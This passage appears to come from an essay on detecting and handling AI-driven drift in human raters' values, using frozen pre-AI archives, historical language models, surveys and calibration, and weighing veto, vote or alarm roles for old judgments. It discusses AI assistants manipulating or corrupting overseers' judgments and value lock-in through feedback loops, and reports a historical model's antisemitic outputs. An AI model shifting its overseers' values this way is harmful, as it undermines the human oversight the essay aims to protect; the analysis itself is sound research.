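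A stricter employer might want people who have heard nothing about AI. They are about 3% of adults, and Gottfried and colleagues surveyed only 127 of them. After weighting, their answers are about as precise as those from a random sample of 97, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points either way. To find 1,000 such people, the employer would have to survey about 40,000 adults. Half of the 127 were also unsure what effect AI would have on society, so they would need a briefing almost as much as a frozen model would.

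People who don't use chatbots differ from those who do, most of all in age. Among adults aged 65 and over, 77% never use one, compared with 34% of those under 30. Chatbots are used by 66% of upper-income adults and 41% of lower-income adults. Among Asian Americans, 70% use them, while no other racial or ethnic group in the survey exceeds 49%. Use differs little by party or sex. The employer can match the raters and the unexposed group on all these traits if it can find enough young, well-off non-users.

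Matching can't remove the attitudes that keep people away from chatbots. When Pew Research Center asked non-users about possible reasons for not using them, 83% cited a lack of interest, 79% worries about personal information, and 76% doubts about accuracy. These attitudes probably have little to do with someone's views on care homes, but they have a lot to do with views on AI companions. A woman who won't trust a chatbot with her personal information is unlikely to approve of one that asks a lonely man for his. If she disagrees with the rater, the cause may be the distrust that kept her away from AI rather than AI's influence on the rater.

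Living people unexposed to AI are thus a poor comparison group on the questions that the archive can't answer. The employer could reduce the problem by focusing on people who avoid chatbots for more accidental reasons, rather than on principle. Not knowing how to use a chatbot is a major reason for 29% of non-users, and those who don't also distrust chatbots would make a better comparison group.

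AI users also don't necessarily like AI more than non-users do. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots, but Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of them expect AI to harm society, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over. Some young people may have become wary because they use AI so much.

### Comparisons over twenty years

Even if the employer recruited a good panel of unexposed people, it would be hard to keep together. In Pew's survey, 21% of non-users thought they were at least somewhat likely to use a chatbot within a year. If a tenth of the remaining panel started each year, 59% would be left after five years and 12% after twenty. That last 12% would be unusually determined to avoid AI. People aged 65 and over make up about a third of non-users, and most of them will have died by 2046.

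Those who stay will hear about AI from their relatives. A grandson may show his grandmother his AI companion and tell her it helped him through a divorce. Also, if a study pays only people who have never used a chatbot, some users will say they never have.

People in a long-term study age, and they may drop out or give the answers they think the researcher wants. Archives and models with fixed weights avoid these problems. The two versions of talkie that Levine and colleagues released are files of 53.1 and 26.6 gigabytes, and their licence allows anyone to copy them. A researcher in 2046 can run the same text through the same model and get almost exactly the same probabilities. She can also check results published today, which she couldn't do if they came from a panel of people.

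Questioning a model costs very little. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter. A million prompts of 500 tokens each would take a model of talkie's size about

2 × (13 × 10⁹) × 500 × 10⁶ = 1.3 × 10¹⁹

operations. At the speed and price assumed earlier for training, that is about nine hours on one chip and costs less than $30. At five minutes each, a million human judgments would take more than 83,000 hours.

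Collecting a million answers from one model almost eliminates random variation but leaves any bias in the model unchanged, so the answers aren't equivalent to a million separate opinions. The employer would do better to vary the wordings and briefings than to repeat one question.

The strongest argument for frozen records is that unexposed people may run out. Comparing them with overseers works only while AI has little influence on them, and that influence also reaches non-users through conversation, newspapers and the web. If using AI moves overseers by A points, and a fraction λ of that effect reaches unexposed people at second hand, the difference between the groups is

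A − λA = (1 − λ)A.

Suppose A is 10 points. If λ rises from 0.2 to 0.8 over the years, the difference falls from 8 points to 2. An employer who relied on the comparison with living people would conclude that AI's influence had mostly disappeared, when it had spread to nearly everyone. A record from 2021 would still show how far opinion had moved, but not how much of that movement AI caused.

### Using frozen records and living people together

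The simplest combination is to use a frozen model to select cases for people to review. The model can check every answer the raters judge and flag the few hundred where its preference differs most from their verdict. Unexposed people can then discuss those cases thoroughly. They should also see some cases chosen at random, because otherwise nobody would catch an error that the model and the raters share.

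*Time Machine Experiments* suggests narrowing a model from a whole period to one person. Researchers would train an existing model further on that person's writings up to some date, then test it on later writings kept out of training. They could do the same for a community or an institution. The employer might use a carers' forum, training the model on posts up to 2019 and testing it on posts from 2020 and 2021. The forum would represent only its members, but the employer could check the model against what those members wrote later, including advice on cases that no survey covered.

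In another of the paper's designs, researchers would train one copy of a 1930 model on later text that includes the Second World War, and a second copy on text about a world without it. The employer could similarly update a 2021 model with text from 2022 to 2026 that AI had no part in. The model would then reflect recent changes in pensions and care homes. But nobody could check it against a real population, because no society went through those years without AI. Filters also miss a good deal of AI-written text, so the update might bring in AI's influence.

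The most useful step now is to record what unexposed people think while there are still plenty of them. The employer could have human interviewers put 100 cases to 1,000 non-users in 2026. If each person judged 20 cases, every case would receive 200 verdicts. The interviewers should write down people's reasons and any questions they ask before answering. By 2036 the interviews would also be a frozen reference. Unlike anything from 2021, they would include the views of people who had considered today's AI companions and could explain what they thought. However, those views would reflect five years of ordinary change since 2021 and some second-hand AI influence.

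The questions would also help in writing fair briefings. If most people ask who makes money from the companion before they say whether it should be allowed to discourage the man from calling his brother, a briefing that leaves out who makes money isn't fair, whatever its writer thinks.

The verdicts could be used to calibrate a frozen model. For each case, let s be the share of people who approve and v the model's log-probability difference between approval and condemnation. On 70 of the cases, the employer would find the values of α and β that best fit

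log( s / (1 − s) ) = α + βv,

and then see how well the formula predicts the other 30. If β is close to zero, the model's probabilities say almost nothing about what people think. If the predictions are good for family questions and poor for AI companions, the employer should use the model only for family questions. The calibrated model would estimate what non-users thought in 2026, not what people thought in 2021, so the employer should keep the uncalibrated figures as well.

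## Whether earlier judgment should have authority over later judgment

Suppose the care-home rater now approves when a chatbot tells a son to move his mother without asking what she wants, and her employer has good evidence that most people in 2021 would have rejected that answer. The employer must still decide which judgment to use when it trains its next system. The argument for using the earlier one runs like this:

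1. People made the earlier judgments without any influence from AI.
2. AI can corrupt people's judgment without their noticing.
3. So where earlier and later judgments conflict, the earlier ones should prevail.

The first premise is close to true of text from before 2022, and the experiments on autocomplete and persuasion give the second some support. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because AI can also teach people things, and people change their minds for reasons unrelated to AI. The argument also needs the premise that changed judgments result more often from corruption than from learning.

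If wrongly following the earlier judgment is as bad as wrongly following the later one, the employer should follow the earlier judgments only if the later judgment is worse in more than half of the cases where they conflict. In the worked example on measuring drift, approval among overseers was 12 points higher than in the 2021 survey, and only 5 of those points were linked to AI. If all of AI's influence was for the worse and all the ordinary change was for the better, the later judgment is worse in about 5/12, or 42%, of conflicts, so deferring to 2021 would be wrong more often than right. Someone who thinks the ordinary change was also for the worse will get a higher figure, but only by relying on a present opinion about which changes were good, and the argument for deferring was supposed to make such opinions unnecessary.

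### Other influences on earlier judgment

People who have never used a chatbot can still be misled by propaganda, prejudice or ignorance. In a 1936 Gallup poll, about four in five respondents disapproved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. Most school districts at the time refused to hire married women as teachers. Many people believed that a working wife took a job from a man with a family to support, although few men applied for jobs as typists or nurses. Gallup also designed its samples to represent voters as it imagined them, and only about a third of the people it interviewed in those years were women.

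When the General Social Survey asked much the same question in 1998, about four in five approved of wives taking jobs. Chatbots played no part in that change. An employer that deferred to a record from around 1930 would train its systems to discourage wives from taking jobs.

A defender of deference can answer that nobody proposes to use 1930 as the standard. The changes between 1930 and 2021 happened without AI, so on this view we can accept them and treat only later changes as suspect. This is an improvement, but it works only for a while. Commercial radio began in 1920, and by 1930 a worried American could have pointed out that advertisers and politicians were influencing listeners who didn't notice, and that judgments from 1919 were free of this influence. If the country had then made 1919 its standard, it would have had to treat the growing acceptance of working wives as possible contamination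 by radio. If we make 2021 a permanent standard, we risk discounting what people might learn over the next century in the same way.

In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss the argument that natural selection shaped at least some human values in ways that make them unreliable. For example, people may favour their own group because their ancestors left more descendants by doing so, whether or not outsiders matter less. This means a judgment can be free of AI influence and still come from a process that had nothing to do with getting the answer right. But the argument doesn't favour later judgments over earlier ones, since natural selection shaped the people of 2021 and 2026 alike.

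### Fidelity to a period and moral authority

Wieszcz-XIX, the model trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918, is a harder case than the poll because its output is much uglier. Kocur gave it the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" (Galicia was an Austrian province). The middle-sized version produced a passage about a Jewish tavern-keeper who promotes drunkenness and is unfit for local office. The largest version produced an imitation of a demographic report, which gave the number of foreign Jews in Galicia as about 700,000 and, a few lines later, the number of all Jews there as 82,000. The Austrian census of 1910 counted about 870,000 Jews in the province.

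That prompt named the topic, so Kocur also tried prompts that mentioned no group. The largest model referred to a national, ethnic or religious group in 12.4% of 2,577 continuations. Kocur read 32 of these and judged 3 prejudiced. That suggests a rate of roughly 1% of all continuations, although the sample is too small to give a precise figure. Much of the rest is presumably mundane, like the birth notice and the exhibition announcement that the model produced from a neutral opening.

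Kocur defends leaving the model as it is. Polish print of the period contained a great deal of antisemitism, so antisemitic output is evidence that the model learned what was there. Suppressing that output would make the model less useful for historical research. Kocur also recommends that any interactive version offered to the public have a filter and a visible explanation of what the model is.

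These positions are consistent because a model can represent a period faithfully without having moral authority. A historian needs the newspaper column as printed. If Kocur had removed such columns, a researcher using the model could conclude that the Polish press of 1900 treated Jews fairly, and would underestimate how much attitudes have changed since. But the model's accuracy in reproducing the columnist's opinion of who is fit for office is not a reason to share that opinion.

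Removing prejudice from the record would also bring present judgment into it, since someone has to decide which passages are prejudiced. When Kocur had five current language models apply the same written criterion to 301 passages, the share they labelled prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%. An employer who used one of those models to clean an archive from 2021 would be letting a modern AI decide which human opinions to keep. Posts that express contempt for old people should stay in the archive because people wrote them, but the employer doesn't have to act on them.

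### What people would conclude under better conditions

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, argued in 2018 that researchers should stop assuming that the humans who supervise AI are safe. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and Dai expects human values to fail in a similar way. Even an AI trying to help could give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adjust, or find an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

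He also thinks that manipulators have an advantage. They can easily check whether you have adopted the new values, but someone who wants to protect you has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and it is unclear how to do that.

This is one of the clearest statements of the worry behind the second premise, but Dai does not conclude that earlier judgments should prevail. He points out that cutting people off from all outside influence would be very bad for their moral development. He also distrusts old intuitions about new situations. For example, if a computer game accidentally evolved creatures that seemed sentient, nothing in human history would have prepared us to judge by instinct whether it is wrong to switch the game off, or whether saving a copy first matters. Dai suggests that an AI should ultimately answer to the conclusions people would reach after reflecting in a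 safe, supportive environment, free from manipulation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related proposal in 2004, *coherent extrapolated volition*. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act where those wishes agreed. In one of his examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows where it is should give Fred box B, because he would ask for it if he knew.

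Under both proposals, an earlier judgment is a starting point for reflection but has no special authority over the conclusion. A man in 1930 who opposed wives working only because he thought they took men's jobs is like Fred. If he learned that they mostly didn't, he might drop the objection. But a man who thought that wives should obey their husbands might know every relevant fact and still object. The outcome under Yudkowsky's proposal would then depend on whether the man would have changed his mind if he had thought for longer or been more like the man he wished to be.

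Nobody can currently carry out either proposal, and anyone who tried would have to decide which changes of mind count as thinking better. *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, a reply to Dai, points out that the same change can be corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. It adds that as people and AI systems become more closely connected, it will get harder to work out what people would have valued without AI. A record from 2021 can't settle that question, because it ends when people's exposure to chatbots began.

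### Moral progress and lock-in

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky ask what would have happened if Archimedes had built a long-lasting artificial mind with a fixed version of ancient Greece's moral code, which allowed slavery. The philosopher William MacAskill uses the term *value lock-in* for an event that makes one set of values persist for an extremely long time. A fixed record of past values that could overrule living people forever would be one way to cause lock-in, even if people built it to protect themselves from AI.

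In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), Evan Williams gives a reason not to lock in the values of 2021. He observes that nearly every past society did terrible wrongs that most of its members didn't recognize. It would be surprising if ours were an exception. Comparing judgments from two dates, such as 2021 and 2026, also can't reveal a mistake that people make at both, because their judgments will agree and nobody will look further.

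Later judgments are not necessarily better. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that people tend to extend moral concern to outsiders when they feel secure and withdraw it when they feel threatened. On their account, this progress is real, but people can lose it within a generation. An employer that always followed the latest opinion would adopt changes for the worse as well as for the better.

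In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to model how morals change instead of fixing them at one point. They too worry about lock-in, because AI systems learn today's values from today's text and ratings, then pass them back to users. The team collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and further trained two versions of Llama 3, Meta's open model, separately on the text of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. These 18 models stand in for people of the past. The team scores each model's answers to moral questions on 19 dimensions, so it can calculate how close one model's values are to another's.

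An AI system then goes through the centuries in order and faces three challenges. In the first, it has to keep up with values as they change from century to century. In the second, it learns from the values so far and scores higher the closer it comes to the values of later centuries. In the third, the system learns from the human stand-in, the stand-in is further trained on the system's output, and the team compares the result with what happened in history. This last challenge is a simplified version of the care-home rater's situation.

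The simplest method retrains the system on each century's values as they arrive. Others try to predict the next change. If v is a preference and n is the current century, one version assumes that the last change will happen again:

vₙ₊₁ = 2vₙ − vₙ₋₁.

If approval of working wives had gone from 20% to 50%, this rule would predict 80%. Applying it again would give 110%, so the trend can't continue indefinitely. In the experiments, predicting didn't reliably beat following. On the second challenge, with direct preference optimization (the method used on talkie), following scored 31.7 and this kind of prediction scored 30.1. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, prediction scored 29.5 and following scored 23.3. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

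Qiu and colleagues say that they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but in practice they measure progress by closeness to what people valued later. This gives some attractive results over centuries that included the abolition of slavery, but it can go badly wrong over shorter periods. It would have rewarded a system in Germany in 1928 for anticipating the values of 1938. And if AI corrupts human values over the next century, a system that predicts the corruption will get a high score for progress. Whether we defer to the earliest judgment or the latest, we avoid asking which one is right.

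The ProgressGym models would also make poor frozen references. Llama 3 had learned from modern text before the team trained it on the old material, and Qiu and colleagues report that the models have only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

Later work by the same group, *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), is more directly useful to the employer. It defines lock-in as a population becoming confident in false beliefs because of feedback loops. In its mathematical model, this happens when people and AI systems learn from each other in a loop and people trust the AI more than they should. In its simulations, opinions become less diverse before they lock in. The researchers also looked for this loss of diversity in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found that the diversity of concepts fell around the release of new model versions. They say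 this partially supports the hypothesis.

If they are right, the employer should compare both the average opinion and the spread of opinion with those of 2021. Suppose the approval rate for plain recommendations was 40% in both 2021 and 2026. If raters used to disagree about individual letters, but now nearly all approve of the same 40% of letters, they may have begun to take their opinions from the same source. Forcing everyone to follow the majority view of 2021 would reduce diversity in much the same way.

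### Old texts that bind the living

Some past judgments have authority over the present. Originalists hold that the words of the United States Constitution keep the meaning they had at adoption, and that this meaning limits what judges may decide today. The standard complaint, often called the "dead hand" objection, is that this lets the dead rule the living. Thomas Jefferson made a version of it in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He argued that the earth belongs to the living, calculated that a generation lasts about 19 years, and concluded that every law should expire after that long.

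Madison replied that the living inherit improvements as well as laws from the dead and owe something in return, and that if every law expired on schedule, nobody could rely on their property or their government. Antonin Scalia argued in a lecture published in 1989 that originalism is a lesser evil, because judges without a fixed meaning to follow are likely to mistake their own preferences for the law. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, also originalists, argue that constitutional provisions deserve respect because large majorities had to agree to them, and that the living can amend what they dislike by the same demanding process.

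Scalia's reply is the argument that applies best to a frozen reference. A rater who may have absorbed her assistant's preferences is like the judge he worried about, and a fixed record lets her check her judgment against something outside her own head. Madison's point about reliance applies a little, since the employer's customers might reasonably expect its systems to behave much the same next year.

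McGinnis and Rappaport's reply hardly applies to pre-AI text. The people who ratified the Constitution knew they were making law for others, but a columnist who told one reader in 2015 to ask his mother first wasn't trying to bind anyone in 2026. No majority adopted her advice, and no procedure exists for amending it. An employer could create such a procedure, for instance by letting two-thirds of a panel of unexposed people retire an old judgment. But the old judgment would then get its authority from the panel's continued acceptance.

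Even a binding text leaves later generations much to decide. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, promised every person the equal protection of the laws. Five years later the Supreme Court allowed Illinois to refuse a law licence to Myra Bradwell, a married woman, and three justices signed an opinion saying that a woman's mission was to be a wife and mother. Many originalists now distinguish what a law's words mean from how people at the time expected to apply them. Steven Calabresi and Julia Rickert argued in 2011 that the amendment forbids sex discrimination, although most people in 1868 didn't think so.

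An archive raises the same problem. Americans in 1930 widely believed that people should be free to earn an honest living, but also that a wife with a working husband shouldn't have a job. Someone who defers to the general principle will approve of her having a job, which the specific judgment condemns. The archive contains both beliefs, so a person living now has to choose between them.

### Veto, vote or alarm

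How much authority a frozen reference should have depends partly on what happens when it conflicts with present judgment. The employer could rule out any answer that people in 2021 would have rejected, give the reference a fixed weight alongside the raters' opinions, or require the raters to explain why they have departed from the earlier view.

The case for a veto is that nobody can wear it down. A persuasive assistant can work on the rater every day for years without moving the 2021 figures at all. A veto also makes sense when the two kinds of mistake are not equally costly. If C is the harm of acting on a corrupted judgment and L is the harm of throwing away a lesson, the employer should side with the earlier judgment when

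c > L / (C + L).

If a corrupted judgment would do nine times as much harm, the threshold falls from one half to one tenth. The lower threshold might apply to whether an AI may help someone hide the abuse of an elderly person, where a wrong approval could do terrible harm and there is probably little left to learn. It is much less plausible for ordinary advice about care homes. A veto there would block good changes along with bad ones and turn every error in the reference into a rule. It would also give a lot of power to the people who choose the questions and write the briefings for a frozen model.

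A vote seems more moderate. G. K. Chesterton called tradition "the democracy of the dead", and there is something to the idea that a temporary majority shouldn't ignore everyone who came before it. People in 2021 also lacked one source of error that may affect everyone now, so including them could make the combined judgment more accurate. If the reference has weight w, the combined approval rate is

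(1 − w)P + wF,

where P is the approval rate among today's raters and F is the frozen figure. With the earlier figures of 52% and 40%, a weight of one quarter gives 49%. The majority has changed sides, and nobody has given a reason. The employer would also have to justify one quarter instead of one tenth, and it's hard to see how. If the raters keep drifting, a vote delays the result and makes it harder to notice.

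An alarm is least disruptive when the change was a good one, because the raters can write down what they learned and carry on. Since the 1990s, British company law has similarly required listed companies either to follow a code of good governance or to explain publicly why they haven't. The recorded explanations would also be useful, because later reviewers could see whether the same reason kept recurring and whether it was still convincing.

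Showing raters the earlier view probably isn't enough. Participants in *Time Machine Experiments* who talked with talkie were more likely than the comparison group to report that the conversation had changed how they saw the past and present, but not significantly more likely to say that it had made them reconsider their own values. Perhaps talkie's views on race and women's rights were so easy to dismiss that they had little effect, and a view from 2021 would be harder to dismiss. Still, the result suggests that the employer should insist on a written explanation.

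An alarm's main weakness is that a corrupted rater can also write an explanation, and her AI assistant will help her. She should write the explanation without AI, and someone with little exposure to AI should read it. The alarm should also go off only when a difference is large enough to be worth explaining, or people will learn to give the same explanation every time. For most questions, an alarm is the best of the three roles because only it lets the employer find out why people changed their minds. A veto is worth keeping for a short list of serious matters, as long as people can revise the list in public.

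### Whether people in 2021 would have accepted the reasons

After an alarm produces explanations, the employer needs a way to judge them. One natural test is whether people at the reference date would have accepted the reasons. If so, the change looks like something they could have learned; otherwise it looks more like corruption.

The test works well for Fred and his diamond. It also works for the factual part of the dispute about working wives, since many people in 1930 would have dropped the objection about men's jobs if they had seen good evidence against it. But the reason most people would give now is that a woman may decide for herself whether to work. Most husbands in 1930 would have rejected that reason, so the test would count one of the clearest moral improvements of the century as corruption. The Galician columnist would likewise have rejected any argument that began by treating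 Jews as his equals.

The answer also depends on whom the employer imagines asking. Many married women in 1930 already had jobs and needed no persuading. Austria had given Jews equal rights in 1867, so many people in Galicia must have accepted the reasons that the columnist rejected. The archive often leaves out the people most affected by a judgment, and their agreement may be the best sign that a change was for the better.

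The test can also fail in the other direction. In the persuasion experiments, AI persuaded members of the public with long lists of claims, and there is no reason to think that people in 2021 would have resisted any better. A bad argument that can persuade the rater could probably have persuaded them too.

If people at the reference date would accept a share g of good reasons and a share b of bad ones, then their accepting a reason multiplies the odds that it is good by g/b. For example, if they would accept 70% of good reasons and 50% of bad ones (invented figures), even odds become 1.4 to 1, or a 58% chance that the reason is good. Their acceptance is therefore weak evidence unless they are much more likely to accept good reasons than bad ones. A frozen model can't do much to help, because its output tends to follow whatever argument the prompt contains.

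The employer can do better by examining the rater's reason. Suppose she says she now approves of plain recommendations because most sons who write in have already talked to their mothers. That is a factual claim, and a colleague could check it by reading a hundred of the letters. If it is true, she learned something that the people of 2021 may not have known. If only ten of the sons mention such a conversation, the employer should ask where she got the idea, and whether her assistant has been telling her so.
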